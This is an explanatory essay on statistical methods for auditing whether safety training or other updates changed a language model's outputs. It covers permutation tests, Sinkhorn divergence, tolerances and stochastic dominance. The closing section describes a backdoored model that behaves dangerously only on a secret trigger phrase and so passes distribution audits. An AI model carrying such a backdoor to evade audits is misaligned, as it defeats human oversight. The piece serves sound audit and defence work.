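*Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) notes that permutation tests rely on exchangeability, which holds under the null hypothesis when all observations are independent draws from the same distribution. An auditor can meet this condition by drawing a prompt at random for each response. Gao and colleagues sampled this way, so their prompt-response pairs were independent even when the same prompt came up several times.

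Many audits instead use a fixed list of prompts and collect several responses to each. Two responses to a question about phishing usually resemble each other more than either resembles a response about self-harm. Ten responses to each of ten prompts are therefore not 100 independent draws from the model's behaviour in general. Agarwal and Luedtke's eigenvalue threshold also assumes independent observations, so its guarantee does not apply to such data.

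### What goes wrong with free shuffling

Suppose a model always refuses half of all possible prompts and always answers the other half, and its new version behaves identically. An auditor sends ten random prompts to the old version and ten different ones to the new version, and collects ten responses to each prompt. Free shuffling, which ignores the prompt behind each response, treats these as 100 independent responses per version and sets the 5% threshold at a gap of about 14 percentage points in the refusal rate. But the observed gap depends only on which prompts each version received, and it is 20 points or more about half the time, so the false-alarm rate is about 50%.

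Real prompts rarely divide so neatly, but milder clustering can also raise the false alarm rate. In one set of simulations in *Permutation tests under a rotating sampling plan with clustered data* (2020), standard tests that ignored the clusters rejected a true null hypothesis up to 14.2% of the time at a nominal 5% level. With a permutation scheme that accounted for the clusters, the worst rate was 6.4%, which is within simulation error of 5%.

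The error goes the other way if both versions answer the same prompts. Suppose the model refuses five of ten shared prompts 90% of the time and the other five 10% of the time. Each version answers each prompt ten times, so the prompts are balanced between versions. Free shuffling can upset that balance, because one shuffled group may get seven responses to a prompt and the other thirteen. The threshold is again about 14 points, although the gap for an unchanged model now has a standard deviation of only about 4 points. False alarms fall to about one in 1,000, but the test loses much of its power, and detecting a given change takes roughly twice as many responses as it would with a correct threshold.

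Nevalainen, Larocque and colleagues (2018) explain both errors with one variance formula in *Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered Multivariate Data*. Similarity between two responses to the same prompt increases the variance of the difference between groups if both are in the same group, and reduces it if they are in opposite groups. A test that ignores which responses share a prompt leaves out both terms.

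How the auditor should shuffle depends on how prompts were assigned to the two versions. If each prompt went to only one version, the auditor should keep each prompt's responses together and exchange whole prompts that have the same number of responses. This can leave very few possible shuffles. For example, with three prompts per version, there are only ten ways to divide the six prompts into two groups of three, so the p-value can't fall below 10%. If both versions answered every prompt, the auditor should shuffle labels only among responses to the same prompt. The null hypothesis is then that the two versions have the same output distribution on every prompt in the list, and the test is exact at any sample size if the responses to each prompt are independent.

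*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* uses the one-prompt version of this procedure. It collects k responses to an original prompt and k to an altered one, then shuffles the labels among those 2k responses. A safety audit would shuffle the labels among old and new responses to each prompt, then combine the results across prompts. The aggregated test over several values of ε needs no other change, as long as it uses the same within-prompt shuffles for every ε.

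### The Sinkhorn divergence within prompts

Within-prompt shuffling is valid with any statistic, including a divergence that pools all the prompts, but pooling can hide changes. If the old version always refuses prompt A and answers prompt B, and the new version does the reverse, embeddings that reflect only whether a response is a refusal will have the same pooled distribution for both versions. Comparing responses separately for each prompt would reveal the change.

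In transport terms, this means mass cannot move from one prompt to another. Chemseddine, Hagemann and colleagues (2024) proved in *Conditional Wasserstein Distances with Applications in Bayesian OT Flow Matching* that, without the entropy term, the restricted transport cost equals the average of the costs within each condition (here, each prompt), and the unrestricted cost is the same or lower.

With the entropy term, the calculation takes one more step. Let π_i be the weight of prompt i, the same for both versions, and let P_i and Q_i be the old and new distributions of responses to it. If no mass can leave its prompt, the whole coupling consists of a separate coupling γ_i for each prompt, scaled by π_i. Its divergence from independence is

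Σ_i π_i Σ γ_i(x, y) log( π_i γ_i(x, y) / (π_i P_i(x) π_i Q_i(y)) ).

One π_i cancels inside the logarithm and the other leaves a term log(1/π_i), which does not depend on the coupling. The restricted cost is therefore

Σ_i π_i OT_ε(P_i, Q_i) + εH, where H = Σ_i π_i log(1/π_i).

The extra constant εH is the price of always knowing which prompt the mass came from. With 100 equally weighted prompts and ε = 1, it is 4.6, more than twice the largest possible transport cost between two embeddings of length 1. But each version's cost to itself contains the same constant. The Sinkhorn divergence subtracts half of each self-cost, so the constants cancel (εH − ½εH − ½εH = 0), leaving

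S_ε = Σ_i π_i S_ε(P_i, Q_i).

This weighted average is zero only if every per-prompt divergence is zero, so changes on different prompts can't offset each other. It also takes less computation than the pooled divergence. With 100 prompts and ten responses per prompt from each version, the transport tables have 10,000 entries in total, compared with a million for the pooled divergence. The auditor should set ε from distances between responses to the same prompt, since distances between topics no longer enter the calculation.

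### How many responses per prompt

The test has no power if the auditor samples only one response per version per prompt, however many prompts they add. The self-costs are then zero, and the divergence at each prompt is half the squared distance between the two responses, which stays the same when their labels are swapped. For example, if the old version always produced a response at −1 and the new one always produced a response at +1, the statistic would be 2 for every shuffle and the p-value would be 1.

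An auditor who already has such data can swap labels within prompts but use the pooled divergence. In the same example, the original labelling separates the −1s from the +1s completely, while most shuffles mix them almost evenly, so the test would easily detect the change. It would still miss changes that cancel across prompts.

Two responses per version are enough for the per-prompt test to work. If the old responses are a and b and the new ones are c and d, there are six ways to label two of the four "old". Exchanging the two groups leaves the divergence the same, so only three splits are distinct: ab against cd, ac against bd, and ad against bc. If a and b are at −1 and c and d are at +1, the original split has a divergence of 2 and the others have a divergence of 0. The smallest possible p-value from one prompt is therefore ⅓. Three prompts give 3³ = 27 combinations, so the smallest possible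 p-value falls to 0.037.

| Responses per version per prompt | Distinct splits per prompt | Fewest prompts that can give p ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 35 | 1 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 1 |

These are the minimum requirements for rejection to be possible, and useful power takes more data. Each per-prompt divergence is biased upward in a small sample. Averaging over more prompts doesn't remove this bias, but shuffling still accounts for it.

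Adding prompts can reduce the test's power if the total number of responses is fixed. For a small change of equal size on every prompt, the noise in the average divergence then grows with the square root of the number of prompts, so spreading 1,000 responses from each version over 100 prompts instead of 25 roughly doubles the noise. Gao and colleagues found that power rose when they added prompts, but they kept an average of ten responses per prompt, so the total number of responses rose too. An auditor with a fixed budget has to weigh sensitivity on each prompt against the chance of including a prompt on which behaviour changed.

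### These prompts and all prompts of their kind

If the within-prompt test rejects, the versions probably differ on at least one prompt in the list. Under the usual 5% standard, the rejection is also evidence against the claim that they behave identically on all prompts of that kind. But it does not show how common the difference is, because the whole result might come from three prompts out of 100.

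Estimating how common a behaviour change is requires a random sample of prompts, and the number of prompts limits the precision of the estimate. If behaviour changed on 3 of 100 randomly chosen prompts, the 95% interval for the share of all such prompts affected is roughly 0.6% to 8.5%. If it changed on none of them, up to about 3% of all such prompts could still be affected. Collecting 1,000 responses to each prompt would not narrow either range, although it would help establish on which of the 100 prompts behaviour had changed.

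Paraphrases complicate the count, so Kaplan resampled whole question stems. Within-prompt shuffling needs no such adjustment because its result applies only to the exact wordings used. An auditor who wants to estimate how far a change extends beyond those wordings has to keep paraphrases of the same question together when resampling.

### Allowing for harmless rewordings

A trivial change of wording can alter a model's output distribution. *Testing for LLM response differences* gives an example in which Llama 3 8B is asked whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, then asked again with his name written as "R.A. Fisher". Across 168,700 yes-or-no responses to each question, the model answered "yes" 87.0% of the time to the first and 94.8% of the time to the second. A figure caption also gives the second question a slightly different ending, so the full stops may not explain the whole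 gap. An ordinary test correctly finds that the two distributions differ, but few users would care about the difference.

The paper therefore replaces the null hypothesis with the hypothesis that a new query's probability of a "yes" lies within the range spanned by a set of rewordings. The user first specifies which rewordings should count as equivalent. The test draws m of them, collects r responses to each and estimates each one's probability of a "yes". It does the same for the new query and rejects the null hypothesis if the smallest gap between the new estimate and any of the m others exceeds a threshold.

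The method estimates this range from a small pilot sample, then chooses m, r and the threshold to suit the budget. In one run with a budget of five million responses, it estimated the range as 89.8% to 100% and chose 26 rewordings, about 192,000 responses to each and a threshold of 8.5 points. The test would therefore reliably reject a new query only if its "yes" rate were below about 81%. In the experiments, the test greatly reduced rejections caused by the full stops. It kept some power when "geneticist" replaced "statistician", and more when "eugenicist" did.

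The method is far from practical for safety audits. It handles only yes-or-no responses, and in the Fisher example it needed two million of them before its theoretical bound on the false-alarm rate fell below 10%. Generating all the responses for the experiment took about 100 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $200. That is affordable for an 8-billion-parameter model, but generating as many long answers from a large model would not be. The guarantee also assumes that the rewordings' probabilities are spread uniformly over their range, but the paper's own estimates were not.

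Gao and colleagues used a simpler rule when they had two acceptable reference models, one in 32-bit and one in 16-bit arithmetic. They tested a service against each and rejected it only if both tests rejected. If the service matches either reference, that reference's test rejects at most 5% of the time (or whatever level the auditor sets), so the combined rule also rejects at most that often. The same argument would apply to a Sinkhorn test and to any finite list of acceptable versions. The rule loses some power, and it doesn't limit false alarms for a harmless variant that is missing from the list.

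Neither rule is needed just to compare two versions of a model. If both receive exactly the same wordings, sensitivity to wording cannot cause a false alarm. But the prompts can differ without the auditor knowing. Gao and colleagues found that the default template for Llama 3.1, which formats the user's message before the model receives it, inserted the current date. An auditor who used that template to test the old version in March and the new one in June would be sending them different prompts.

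### Other causes of false alarms

A mismatch in sampling settings can be much easier to detect than a change in the model. When Gao and colleagues compared three models at temperature 1 with the same models at 0.5 and 1.5, their test rejected 97–100% of the time. These rejections are correct, as are those caused by an added system prompt. They are false alarms only if the auditor attributes them to training.

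Length limits can have a similar effect. Gao and colleagues pad short responses with a special token, so limits of 50 tokens for one version and 250 for the other could produce up to 200 mismatched positions. A reasoning model may also reach its token limit before answering. Kaplan allowed up to 8,000 tokens and asked again up to three times if no answer appeared. If an auditor dropped unanswered questions instead, a tighter limit for one version could change which of its responses remained in the sample.

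The systems that run a model can also change its responses. The Hamming test rarely detected the difference between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic with small samples, but other tests detected even this difference with full power once the samples were large enough. Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. Some services also use semantic caching, which returns a stored response to a similar earlier request. Ten requests might then produce ten copies of one response, which breaks the independence that within-prompt shuffling requires. Where possible, an auditor should turn caching off, run both versions on the same servers with the same settings, and send the requests in random order.

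The auditor's own choices are another source of error. Trying ten embeddings or several values of ε and reporting only the smallest p-value raises the false-alarm rate. So does keeping only the prompts on which the two versions look most different, because some prompts will look different by chance. Kaplan fixed the main comparison and analysis before each experiment and labelled later analyses exploratory. An auditor can also use pilot data to choose the embedding, ε and prompts, and then collect new responses for the test.

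### Running the test on an unchanged model

An auditor can check for all these problems at once by collecting two samples from one unchanged model and running the entire test on them, as Kaplan did for his trait scores. Apart from the model, the samples should differ in every way the real ones will. If the real audit compares responses collected three months apart on different servers, the check should too.

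Randomly splitting a single batch of responses is not an adequate substitute, because it can reveal a bug in the code but not a flaw in how the auditor collected the data. A random split makes the labels exchangeable by construction, so a correctly programmed permutation test will pass even if the servers, dates or templates in the real audit differ.

One comparison is not enough to check the false-alarm rate either, because a test with a 20% rate would still pass four times out of five. An auditor needs about 150 comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 10% from the intended 5%. If that many is impractical, the auditor can look at the p-values, which should be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. A cluster of low values would be a warning even if few fell below 0.05.

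These checks can reveal problems that are specific to one set of prompts. In their main simulations, Gao and colleagues compared eight models with themselves and found false-alarm rates of 4–7% at a nominal 5% level. In their audit of commercial services, they used a 1% level and required both reference tests to reject, which should have made false alarms even rarer, but the unchanged Llama 3.1 8B failed 10% of the time on coding prompts. This did not lead them to wrongly accuse a service, because they flagged a service only if it failed at least half of ten repeated tests. An auditor who ran the test only once would not have had that protection.

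If an unchanged model fails the test because server instances differ, collecting more responses from the same two instances will make it more likely to fail. The auditor can instead treat each instance as a cluster, run each version on several instances, and shuffle whole instances between versions. Four instances per version would be just enough for a p-value below 5%, because they allow 35 distinct divisions.

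## What a detected difference says about safety

Developers run safety training to change a model's responses, so the null hypothesis of no change is false before the auditor collects any data. A test with enough responses will almost certainly reject it. The rejection would be correct, but it would not show whether the model now writes complete phishing emails, has stopped apologising or gives answers that are ten words longer.

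In this situation, the result depends mainly on the sample size. In the ten-dimensional example, about 3,300 responses from each model give the Sinkhorn test an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 in the mean, even though two responses from the same model are typically 4.5 apart. Ma and colleagues had the same problem when they compared 5,000 bicycle hires by members with 5,000 by casual riders. Every test they tried gave an extremely small p-value, and they concluded mainly that the difference was detectable. Gao and colleagues' test for language models could often detect even brief fine-tuning on unrelated computer code.

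The test is more informative if the auditor allows for some change, compares the detected change with a harmless one, traces it to particular responses, or checks whether it is for the worse.

### Allowing a stated amount of change

An auditor can replace the null hypothesis P = Q with the hypothesis that the distance between P and Q is at most a tolerance, τ. Richter and colleagues built this option into their test of toxicity scores, which run from 0 to 1. They define the distance between two models as the largest gap in averages that a small neural network φ can produce by transforming the scores:

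D = max over φ of [ E φ(s) − E φ(s′) ],

where s is a score from the old model and s′ a score from the new one. The network's output must stay between −½ and ½. Comparing mean toxicity amounts to one choice of φ, but the network can also learn to respond only to scores above 0.8, for example.

The test works like a series of bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, after each prompt, multiplies it by

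(1 + φ(s) − φ(s′)) / e^τ,

using a φ trained only on earlier responses. If the distance is at most τ, this factor averages at most (1 + τ)/e^τ, which is never above 1, so the bets make no money on average. A gambler in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 into 20. The test therefore rejects at the 5% level when its wealth reaches 20.

This limit covers the whole series of bets, so the auditor can look at the result after every batch and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Doing this with an ordinary test produces extra false alarms. When Richter and colleagues repeated a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after each batch of 25, it gave false alarms in 2 of 24 runs (8.3%) on each of two of the three unchanged models. With so few runs, the experiment illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it well. A permutation test with the Sinkhorn divergence has the same weakness,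 so the auditor must either fix the number of responses in advance or divide the 5% limit among the planned looks.

In their main experiment, Richter and colleagues set τ to zero. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on 50,000 unsafe responses and saved ten versions of each model along the way. They compared the toxicity of continuations from each version with the toxicity of continuations from the original model. Even for the Llama versions closest to the original, the test detected the change in almost 80% of 48 runs, with up to 2,000 prompts per run. It needed fewer prompts to detect changes in versions further from the original. The false alarm rate on the three original models stayed below 5%. When the researchers compared each altered Llama version with itself, nine of the ten gave no false alarms and one gave them in two of 24 runs (8%).

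They then tried positive tolerances on five copies of Llama 3 they had fine-tuned on ordinary tasks, such as translation and coding. The smallest tolerance, 0.0038, was the distance Llama 3 itself moved when they changed its temperature, length limit and one other sampling setting. At that tolerance, the test flagged all five copies every time. As they raised the tolerance τ towards a copy's own estimated distance, the detection rate fell, as expected. For one copy, at two tolerances above its distance, the test still rejected in 3 of 24 runs. A true 5% rejection rate would produce three or more rejections about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a fault.

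### What the Llama comparison says about averages

Richter and colleagues also plotted mean toxicity against distributional distance for seven Llama variants: the five copies, the original with altered sampling settings, and a version trained to refuse less. Mean toxicity and two measures of distance rose together.

This is what we would expect if fine-tuning raised toxicity throughout the distribution of responses. With one score per response and the absolute difference between scores as the cost, the transport cost equals the difference in means whenever every quantile moves in the same direction. The two can differ only if some quantiles rise while others fall.

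The result therefore counts against any claim that averages usually miss changes in toxicity, at least for these models. It provides little evidence about whether averages can miss such changes, because the researchers did not look for variants with equal means. Their example of a difference that averages miss is theoretical. A normal and a Poisson distribution can both have a mean and variance of 1, but about 16% of the normal distribution lies below zero (the paper gives 18%) and none of the Poisson distribution does. If scores below zero were unsafe, the mean and standard deviation would not show this difference in safety.

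### Choosing the tolerance

A distance of 0.0038 is hard for a developer to interpret, so Richter and colleagues set their tolerances by measuring familiar changes. In a translation experiment, they set the tolerance, τ, to the distance between Llama 3 8B with and without worked examples in its prompts. The test then flagged another model, Aya-23-8B, in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts. But Aya translated better, with a mean score of 0.297 against 0.168, so the test had flagged an improvement.

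The same method gave a very loose tolerance for larger models. Adding worked examples raised the mean score of Llama 3 70B from 0.079 to 0.121, which set the tolerance τ at 0.0604. The larger Aya model scored 0.123, more than 50% better than Llama without examples, yet the test found no difference beyond the tolerance in up to 600 prompts. A reference change that seems minor can therefore set a tolerance loose enough to hide a large difference between models.

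The estimated distance can also depend on the amount of data. For two of the fine-tuned Llama versions, it kept rising as prompts were added, up to the full set, because the network kept detecting new differences. An auditor should therefore measure τ with the same number of responses as the test will use.

Changes close to the tolerance remain hard to classify. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) deals with this by setting two values, a shift to tolerate and a larger shift that requires action. For Gaussian data, evidence for an alarm grows on average only if the true shift is past the midpoint between them. If the values were 2 and 6 percentage points, the midpoint would be 4, so a true shift of 3 points would usually not trigger an alarm.

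In principle, a test based on the Sinkhorn divergence can also allow a tolerance τ. Agarwal and Luedtke prove that their first-order estimate of the divergence is approximately normal when the distributions differ, so an auditor could subtract 1.645 standard errors from the estimate and reject only if the result exceeded τ. Shuffling the labels would not work here, because it shows how the statistic behaves when the models are equal, not when they are τ apart.

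With text embeddings, however, there may be no suitable tolerance τ. If each model always gives a single response, the Sinkhorn divergence is the transport cost between the two responses. In Frias's audit, that cost was 0.131 for one harmless restatement and 0.039 for the dangerous reversal, so a tolerance wide enough for the restatement would also permit the reversal. Tolerances make more sense for scores with a known meaning, such as toxicity or severity, than for raw embeddings.

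### Comparing with harmless retraining

Another way to interpret a difference is to check whether harmless training would have produced one just as large. Kaplan used a similar control when he compared models trained on harmful medical advice with models trained on correct advice. A developer could train the original model on harmless text, using the same number of steps and settings as the safety training, and then compare the two trained models' divergences from the original.

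One control run is not enough, because two runs on similar data can produce models that behave differently. Suppose the developer trains 19 control models and measures how far each has moved from the old model. If the safety-trained model is just another draw from the same process, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It would then rank furthest from the old model only 1 time in 20, so that result has a p-value of 5%. Nineteen extra runs might be practical for a short fine-tuning of a small model, but hardly for the full post-training of a large one. No published study appears to have done this with a transport test.

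The control may not be harmless either. All five of Richter and colleagues' Llama copies became more toxic after training on ordinary tasks. The most toxic copy, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than the version trained to refuse less. If a developer had used that copy as the control, a serious deterioration after safety training could have looked normal. Developers therefore need to test the controls for safety before relying on them.

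It may be easier to choose prompts on which nobody intended a change. Training a model to refuse requests for phishing emails should not alter its recipes or its explanations of tax law. On those prompts, the null hypothesis of no change matches what the developer wanted, so rejecting it points to a side effect. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the null hypothesis will still often be false, so the auditor needs a tolerance or a control here too. This approach also leaves out harmful requests, where a change from mild to severe responses would appear.

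### Finding the responses behind a difference

A rejection is much more useful if the auditor can find out which responses caused it. The Sinkhorn algorithm already produces most of the necessary information. When it matches old responses with new ones, it gives each new response y a column term, g(y). When it matches the new responses with themselves, it gives y a second term, g_self(y). The difference is

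v(y) = g(y) − g_self(y).

Each old response gets a similar score from its row terms. Agarwal and Luedtke call these scores centred potentials. The Sinkhorn divergence is the average score of the old responses plus the average score of the new ones, so high-scoring responses contribute most to it. A response's score also shows how quickly the divergence would grow if its model gave that kind of response slightly more often.

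In the earlier case, all the old responses sit at one point and 1% of the new ones move to a point 3 units away. At ε = 1, the unmoved 99% score −0.0045 each and the 1% that moved score 2.25. The weighted average of these scores is the divergence, 0.018. In a sample of 1,000 new responses, about ten would have moved, and sorting by score would put them all at the top. If a behaviour had disappeared instead, the high scores would belong to old responses, so the auditor should read the highest-scoring responses in both the old and new sets.

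Real text would not sort this neatly, because the ordinary responses also vary. The scores depend on an imperfect embedding, so a long or oddly formatted answer could rank above a dangerous one. Some response will rank first even if the model has not changed. The auditor should use the top-ranked responses to form hypotheses about what may have changed, then test each hypothesis on new responses.

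The map-based test gives a different kind of information. The difference between its two maps can be drawn as an arrow at each point of the reference ball, and Ma and colleagues did this for several two-dimensional changes with 2,000 observations per group. The arrows formed a radial pattern when the second distribution was more spread out and a shearing pattern when its correlation changed, although the two coordinates contributed about equally to the statistic in both cases. On the bicycle data, the north–south coordinate accounted for 57% of the statistic and the east–west coordinate for 43%.

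Those figures are easy to read because they use latitude and longitude. A single coordinate of a text embedding usually has no clear meaning, and nobody can plot arrows in 500 dimensions. The method would work better on a short list of safety scores, where an auditor might learn, for example, that severity accounted for 80% of the difference and length for 5%. Nobody appears to have tested either the potentials or the maps on a language model's responses.

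In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) tested the later step, turning a difference into a description that people can check. They gave the same prompts to a model before and after a change and grouped the prompts by topic. For each group, a language model read about 20 pairs of responses and proposed a difference. A second model, which was not told where each response came from, then scored responses to other prompts by how well they fitted the description. The researchers kept a description only if these scores separated the original model from the changed one, after correcting for the number of descriptions they tried.

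To check the method, they instructed a model to adopt each of 36 personas, such as a particular attitude or interest. In each of the four runs for every persona, at least one validated description from an unrelated group of prompts identified the persona. They then examined Llama 3 8B after knowledge editing had altered ten of its facts. An average based on yes-or-no answers to personality questions hardly changed, but the edited model's full responses often drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, apparently because one of the edits concerned Albania's capital. The model also seemed more willing to justify harm or deception.

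This is good evidence that an average can miss a change visible in the text, although the average came from single-word answers and the change was not safety training. The finding about harm is less secure because it comes from a summary of the validated descriptions, and Pope and colleagues did not test the summary's themes separately. A typical description also mixes tone, style and content, so the second model may have recognised the edited version by its tone alone.

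The method found few differences where little had changed. The researchers compared Llama 2 7B with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. None of 135 descriptions passed the check on personality prompts, but about 10 of 50 did on prompts that asked the model to complete statements, many of them about people. On those prompts, the altered model gave vaguer and less accurate answers. Each description cost about nine cents to produce and check. Pope and colleagues warn that their method looks at typical responses and may miss rare failures. Choosing the 20 pairs by transport score instead of at random might help catch such failures, but nobody has tried it.

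### Asking whether the change is for the worse

A distance does not show whether a model has become safer or more dangerous. If direction matters, the simplest approach is to test whether an average differs from zero by more than a tolerance τ in either direction. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) gives each prompt a value of 1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. It then uses four betting tests, which share the same human labels, to decide whether the mean is above τ, below −τ or in between. The chance of a wrong decision is at most 5%, no matter when the labelling stops.

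In Zhou and colleagues' method, a judge model predicts the answers in advance and helps choose which prompts people should label. In simulations and on two question-answering datasets, this took fewer labels than the alternatives. A safety auditor could replace "correct" with "safe" and then conclude that any change was within the tolerance, which is much stronger than finding no significant difference. But the method compares averages, so in the phishing example it would show no change in the share of safe responses.

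Stochastic dominance keeps the direction of a difference without reducing the scores to a mean. It compares the old and new responses rank by rank after each set is sorted by severity. If the new response is at least as severe at every rank, the new model dominates the old one in harmfulness. The violation ratio measures how far the data depart from this pattern. It is the sum of squared differences at ranks where the new response is less severe, divided by the sum of squared differences at all ranks. In the phishing example, ninety ranks are tied and ten rise from 2 to 5, so the ratio is 0 and the new model dominates. If ten responses that all scored 3 split into five 2s and five 4s, the ratio is ½ and neither model dominates.

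Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, extended this to several scores at once. Several scores give no single ranking, so they use a coupling. If higher scores are better, model X dominates model Y when some coupling matches every response from Y with one from X that is at least as good on every score. To measure departures from this, they give each transport plan a penalty that is high where Y scores better than X and low where X scores better than Y. They add the usual entropy term, find the plan that minimises the total, and divide its penalty by that of a plan penalised for differences in both directions.

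This ratio has an approximately normal sampling error, unlike the Sinkhorn divergence of two equal distributions, and an ordinary bootstrap can estimate its standard error. The auditor sets a threshold for the ratio and concludes that X nearly dominates Y only if the estimate is at least 1.645 standard errors below the threshold. With large samples, this limits the chance of wrongly concluding that X nearly dominates Y to about 5%.

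Rioux and colleagues applied a version of the test to 12 language models, scoring each response on nine automatic measures of text quality. They compared every pair of models, corrected for the number of comparisons and combined the results into a ranking. This ranking agreed better with one based on ChatGPT's judgements than the rankings from two methods that first merged the nine measures into one number. None of the measures concerned safety, and the models were different systems, not versions of the same system before and after training.

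There is also a problem with the cost they used for the language models. For each score, with z the amount by which Y beats X, the cost is h(z) = log(1 + e^(βz)), where β sets its steepness. A little algebra gives

h(z) − h(−z) = βz.

Swapping the two models therefore changes the average cost of any coupling by β times the difference between the models' mean scores, summed over all the measures. The entropy term and the denominator stay the same, so of any two models, the one with the higher total of average scores always has the lower violation ratio. The size of the ratio still depends on the whole distributions, and a ranking of many models can too, but averages alone determine the direction of each pairwise comparison. Rioux and colleagues also describe a cost without this property, which is e^(−1/z) for positive z and exactly zero whenever X is at least as good. That cost would be a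 better choice for an auditor who suspects that a model has a good average but a bad tail.

Any dominance test needs scores ordered from worse to better. Embeddings have no such order, so the auditor still has to choose what to measure.

### Screening, regression checks and certificates

The evidence best supports using a general two-sample test as a screen. Richter and colleagues call theirs a "screening tool" that can show where a full evaluation is worth running. After a rejection, evaluators read some of the responses, describe the difference and check it on new responses. A false alarm wastes a few hours, and a miss does no harm as long as the usual safety evaluations still go ahead.

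The test also suits regression checks, in which a developer checks that an update hasn't changed behaviour it was meant to preserve. When a company moves a model to new servers or compresses it, it is reasonable to start from the hypothesis of no meaningful change, so rejecting that hypothesis is informative. Fine-tuning is meant to change behaviour, so the same check then needs a tolerance for expected differences.

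Passing the test does not show that a model is safe. Suppose training gives a model a backdoor that makes it behave dangerously only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. If none of the auditor's prompts contains the phrase, the old and new responses can have the same distribution, and a test at the 5% level will then flag a difference no more than 5% of the time, however many responses the auditor collects. Richter and colleagues say that their test is not designed to find changes this isolated. Even without a backdoor, a pass means only that the new model resembles the old one on the chosen prompts, so if the old model helped with phishing one time in ten, the new one probably does too.
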